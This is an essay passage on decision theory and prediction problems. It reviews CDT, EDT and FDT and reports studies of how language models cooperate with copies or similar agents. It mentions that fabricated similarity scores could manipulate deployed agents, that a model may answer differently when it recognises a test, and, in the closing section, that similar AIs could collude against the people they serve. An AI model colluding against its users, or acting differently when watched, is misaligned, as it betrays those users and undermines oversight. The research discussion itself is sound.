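Neal objects that forbidding randomness can amount to forbidding CDT. He discusses Newcomb insurance, a problem in which a participant takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. In Neal's version, she can press a button to change her tentative choice until a timer stops at a moment she can't foresee. Whichever choice she has tentatively made, the other looks better, so she keeps pressing, and her final choice is effectively random. Neal suggests that the argument might extend to the Adversarial Offer, but he doesn't show that it does. I find it plausible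 for people, but a copy of a deterministic program, given the same inputs, would press the button at the same moments.

If the seller predicts the buyer by running a copy of him, the buyer might wonder whether he is the copy. The same thought can lead a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far this reasoning extends when agents can randomise and other parties' behaviour depends on the agent's probabilities of acting. If that dependence is smooth, the paper proves that CDT permits the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, given suitable beliefs about which copy the agent is. If the dependence can jump, no reasonable way of forming such beliefs works in every case. A seller who leaves both boxes empty whenever there is any chance that the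 buyer will decide by coin toss would create such a jump.

The thought that he might be the seller's copy of him doesn't lead a deterministic buyer to refuse both boxes either. Suppose the copy is perfect, and the buyer expects to buy nothing but thinks he is equally likely to be the real buyer or the copy. If he is the real buyer, both boxes hold $3 and buying one gains him $2. If he is the copy, buying a box makes the seller leave it empty, which makes no difference because the real buyer won't buy it. Buying a box therefore looks worth $1 on average.

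### Choices that still look best once made

Some causal theorists accept only ratifiable choices, those that still look best once the agent knows it will make them. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but none of the buyer's options in the Adversarial Offer is. If he knows he will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he knows he will buy nothing, either box looks worth buying. If he has a coin that the seller can't predict, tossing it to choose a box is ratifiable and profitable. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, the buyer again has no ratifiable choice.

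I think the strongest reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer is Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices*, which develops this idea. Schwarz argues that CDT, properly understood, never recommends buying a box. On his version, a choice must maximise expected utility at the time the agent makes it, so the buyer can't settle on either box and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. The buyer also does better than an EDT agent, who gains nothing.

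If the buyer can foresee her own choice, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. Paying on Monday might then be sensible for somebody who expects to do something silly on Tuesday. This response protects CDT from the charge that it recommends a loss. It is less useful to a programmer, because a program has to do something and may be easy to predict.

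Schwarz admits that a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow is harder for CDT. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it and a $100 debt in the box before it. Suppose the agent has taken A. If he expects to keep it, A is probably empty and B holds $100. If he expects to swap, A probably holds the debt and B is empty. Either way B looks $100 better, so under CDT he should pay the $60 to swap. If the predictor is perfect, he ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps his first box and loses nothing.

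Staying undecided doesn't help here, because swapping is a stable choice. Schwarz replies that the set-up favours EDT agents, since the predictor puts a debt in the first box if the agent will swap and leaves it empty otherwise. But the agent could still have kept his $60.

### Following a plan, or using several probabilities

On Monday, the buyer could instead choose a policy for both days and stick to it. Buying nothing on either day always leaves him $0.20 better off than paying to cancel the sale, so he would never pay, and he avoids the Dutch book. But if the seller only offers him the boxes, he has just one decision to make, and the policy version of CDT still has him buy one and lose $0.25 on average.

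It is also unclear when the plan should begin. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has his brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have chosen on Thursday, he takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision comes after the scan, and he takes both boxes. A causal theorist is unlikely to accept that an earlier decision about a peppermint should change how many boxes the agent takes.

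A buyer with imprecise probabilities does better on the original offer. He considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more on every distribution. But he has to give up the usual principle that a rational agent should accept at least one of two complementary bets. He may also turn down good bets from honest sellers, because one of his distributions makes them look bad. I think this is the best of the repairs for an agent that expects to meet people who can predict it, but it changes much more than the agent's response to predictors.

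### Taking money from an EDT agent

An agent that follows EDT can also lose money to someone who predicts it. In XOR blackmail, a case from Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, a homeowner faces a 1% chance of having termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. A blackmailer finds out whether the house has termites and perfectly predicts whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 in exactly two cases: the house is clean and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner will refuse. The owner knows this rule. Soares and Fallenstein have a similar case, Evidential Blackmail, in which the hidden bad news is a scandal.

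If an EDT agent receives the letter, he reasons that paying would mean the house is clean and refusing would mean it has termites, so he pays. A CDT agent refuses, because the money won't remove any termites. Their average costs, counting the times when no letter comes, are:

- owners who would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990
- owners who would refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Before any letter arrives, the EDT agent would pay up to $990 to commit himself to refusing the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares blame failures of this kind on EDT agents' inability to imagine breaking the correlation between their action and their environment. An evidential theorist can correctly reply that, among people who get the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But this comparison leaves out the payers' worst losses, because the blackmailer never writes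 to a payer whose house has termites.

In 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against EDT based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, an experimenter wakes a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erases her memory in between. The argument works only if her choice on one waking is evidence about what she does on another, even if she sees something different then. An evidential theorist could deny this assumption, though it seems reasonable if the two situations are symmetrical.

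These cases make it hard to use exploitability to pick a single winner. EDT, FDT and several other one-boxing theories all avoid the Adversarial Offer, so it counts against orthodox CDT without deciding between them. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, goes further and argues that evidential theorists can't appeal to average winnings at all. In his example, a player sees a coin toss and says "up" or "down". A predictor who knows the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

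| Coin | Player says | Predictor guesses right | Predictor guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

Everybody should say "up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent compares 44 for "down", which reveals how the coin landed, with an average of 34 for "up", which leaves the predictor unsure. It says "down" and averages 42 over the whole game. An agent following Gallow's version of CDT says "up" both times and averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40) / 4 = 127. If the 400 were less than 60, the EDT agent would average more. But that payoff occurs only on heads, where both theories recommend "up", so Weatherson concludes that average winnings are a poor test of which theory chooses correctly. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can use the test, since those theories don't evaluate a choice only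 by what can still follow from it.

A designer may care about the averages anyway. Sjölander proposes measuring a decision theory by how well a population would do if everyone had to follow it. On this measure CDT does $0.25 worse than EDT in the Adversarial Offer, and EDT does $990 worse than CDT in XOR blackmail, so the ranking depends on how often agents meet each kind of problem. For software I would worry more about the Adversarial Offer, because the seller only has to predict the program slightly better than chance, while the blackmailer also has to discover something important that his victim doesn't know.

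## Copies, similar agents and what current AI models choose

The seller in the Adversarial Offer predicts a buyer in order to take his money. An AI may also meet agents that reason as it does, including exact copies of itself, and then both sides can gain by cooperating. The usual example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version the row player's payoff comes first:

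| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players are two copies of one program in identical situations. Under CDT, each copy treats the other's choice as something it can't affect. A copy gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

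An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The values are then:

- cooperate: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p
- defect: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

EDT cooperates when 3p > 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 71%), so the other player doesn't have to be an exact copy.

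TDT and FDT agents cooperate with a copy because they choose as if setting the output of a procedure that both players run. They don't cooperate because of correlations that have some other source. For example, if two agents with unrelated procedures had drunk a soda that pushed both towards the same choice, EDT could recommend cooperating, while FDT would recommend defecting.

EDT and FDT also differ when agents choose partly at random, as language models normally do when they pick their words. Two copies that each cooperate 90% of the time make the same choice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of games, which is above the 5/7 needed for EDT to favour cooperating. But an EDT agent that already knew its own rate of cooperation would learn nothing about the other copy from its own random choice, so defecting would look better to it. The tickle defence leads EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem by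 similar reasoning. An FDT agent sets the rate for both copies at once. If that rate is c, each copy's expected payoff is 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c², which is highest when c is 1.

A causal theorist can reply that each CDT copy did as well as it could, given the other's actual choice. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent could also commit itself in advance, here by editing its code before being copied, and it would do so if it cared how both copies fared.

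### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine language models respond to information about their similarity to another player. They gave each model the rules of a game and told it to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and that the other agent had the same information. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

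When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, much older than the others. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | from never at 0% to always at 100% |
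| GPT-4o | mixes both choices throughout, with a slow rise |
| GPT 5.4 mini | never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to zero |

The six models in the first row reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will probably choose alike became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

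But a score of 60% can mean several things. Most often, the models calculated as if the other player would copy their choice with probability s and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If s were instead the probability p that both players choose alike, the threshold in this game would be 75%.

Some of the models' behaviour followed the first calculation closely. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperating enough to lower the threshold to 20% or less, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%. With more time to reason, Gemini switched sharply at about 50%.

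GPT 5.4 mini, by contrast, argued in one sample at 100% similarity that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that both players would see this and defect. This is a correct prediction of how two CDT agents would play. Gemma argued the same way in one sample at 60% similarity, but in another sample, also at 60%, it calculated that cooperating was worth more.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affected cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the scores, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude Haiku defected throughout. Claude's cooperation no longer fell back to zero at high similarity when the prompt named a benchmark, or standard test, as the source of the score. Claude then cooperated at high rates from 60%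 similarity upwards.

The choice of benchmark named in the prompt made little difference, even though the ten options included moral dilemmas, personality questions and decision theory. Two of the ten consisted of random coin tosses and die rolls, so their scores give an EDT agent no reason to cooperate. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. So the models can work out what to do if another agent is similar, but they are much worse at judging whether a score is evidence of similarity.

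The models also had trouble when a third player was added. In a public goods game, each player may contribute a point to a common pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contributor loses half a point on her own contribution and gains half a point for each other player who contributes. She therefore gains on average by contributing if each of the others is more than 50% likely to follow her example, the same threshold as before. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Only Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%. A single other contributor also helps, so the models' caution isn't justified by the fact, which Kundu and colleagues point out, that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both of the others join in.

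The researchers also had the models play with similarity scores based on their real answers to benchmark questions. An average payoff of 1 means everyone defected, and 2 means everyone cooperated. The average was 1.73 when the scores measured agreement about moral questions, but only 1.02 when they measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, because the models' answers to it differed so much. When the models instead judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations on that exam, the average rose to 1.62, although they had not become any more alike.

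The models benefit from this as long as they all make the same mistake. If another player defects against such a model, that player gets 3 and the model gets nothing. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents. This weakness differs from accepting the Adversarial Offer, where the CDT buyer already knows how accurate the seller's predictions are.

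These results come from only ten samples per decision and mostly from inexpensive models, so they may not hold for the most capable systems.

### Newcomb-like questions

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues built a dataset that covers many more decision problems. Its capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have correct answers. Its attitude questions are about what the agent should do when CDT and EDT disagree. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to give answers more favourable to EDT on the attitude questions.

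In April 2026, Anthropic included this test in section 6.3.6 of the system card, or published test report, for its model Claude Opus 4.7. As Kundu and colleagues note, Anthropic found the same link, with more capable models leaning further towards EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, repeated the test and the finding. Letting a model reason for longer also raised its capability score and its agreement with EDT. The cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) do not list the test among their evaluations.

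The trend may not be towards EDT specifically. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) argues that the graph shows a trend towards some other pattern of decisions, which a test designed to distinguish EDT from CDT can't identify. Members of the dataset's team replied that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all the questions, so the trend fits both theories equally well.

After setting aside questions that partly measure something else, they found 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of these, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so Opus was disagreeing with both. Only two of the 17 clearly set ordinary EDT against FDT and updateless theories. This makes it unlikely that Opus 4.7 departed from EDT mainly because it was following FDT.

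There is better evidence that Mythos 5 leans towards FDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. These numbers rely on the model's own view of what FDT recommends, since Anthropic had no expert answers to compare it with. They also leave out cases where Mythos 5 didn't bring up such theories.

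Yudkowsky suggested checking whether a model takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the lesion problem. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, reports this combination in its title. The combination matches FDT but doesn't rule out EDT, because EDT's defenders use the tickle defence to argue that it recommends smoking too.

A model's answers to famous puzzles may also be a poor guide to what it would do. In one transcript, Mythos 5 recognised a blackmail problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing to pay, and gave what it called the expected answer. It could still pay a real blackmailer. Anthropic says the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

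### Training and the absence of a fixed rule

Training can change both a model's choices and its statements about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment that trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The experiment used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that score well. A player who cooperated lost one point, and the other player gained two.

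The training procedure collected 16 responses to the same prompt and scored each by its average result against the other 15. It then reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator scores 1 against each of the seven other cooperators and −1 against each of the eight defectors, for an average of about −0.07. Each defector scores 2 against each of the eight cooperators and 0 against each of the seven other defectors, for an average of about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

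After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterwards.

The experiment's designers wanted to produce this effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on such a direct version of the problem. Still, the result supports an argument by Alex Mallen, which Anthropic cites, that reinforcement learning may favour CDT because it often selects actions for the reward they cause. More capable models trend in the opposite direction, which suggests that any such pressure has so far been weak or that something else in their training has outweighed it.

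Engineers can also choose a decision rule deliberately. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents a small agent that considers a set of possible environments and picks the option with the best worst case. Its model of the world allows the environment to respond to its policy, and it found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The program handles only simple problems with no changing state, so it gives little evidence about how a large language model would choose.

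A trained language model may not follow any single decision theory. Gemma gave both causal and evidential arguments at the same similarity score, and Claude Haiku often cooperated under one wording but consistently defected under another. The prompt and a large number of samples would be a better guide to Gemma's next choice than a label such as "EDT agent", although one could still say that such a model follows one theory imperfectly, as Soares and Fallenstein expect of practical systems. The label is more useful for a model that keeps making the same kind of choice when the wording and the stakes change, but published tests have so far found only limited consistency of this kind.

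### When cooperation is good for people

Agents that cooperate because they are similar could avoid some harmful conflicts without a contract or a shared history. In the game of chicken that Kundu and colleagues used, two drivers head towards each other and lose 10 points each if neither swerves. In the standard solution for independent players, each goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. Most models played roughly this way when the prompt didn't mention similarity. When the prompt included a similarity score, they usually swerved in every game. Anthropic adds that other agents might find it easier to cooperate with models disposed towards EDT.

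Similar AIs could also cooperate with each other against the interests of the people they serve.

The payoff tables cover only the players, so they don't show whether cooperation harms anyone else. If two delivery robots stop blocking each other's way, their owners benefit and probably nobody loses. When the players gain by harming other people, a designer might prefer two CDT agents that fail to cooperate, even though each of them gets a lower payoff.
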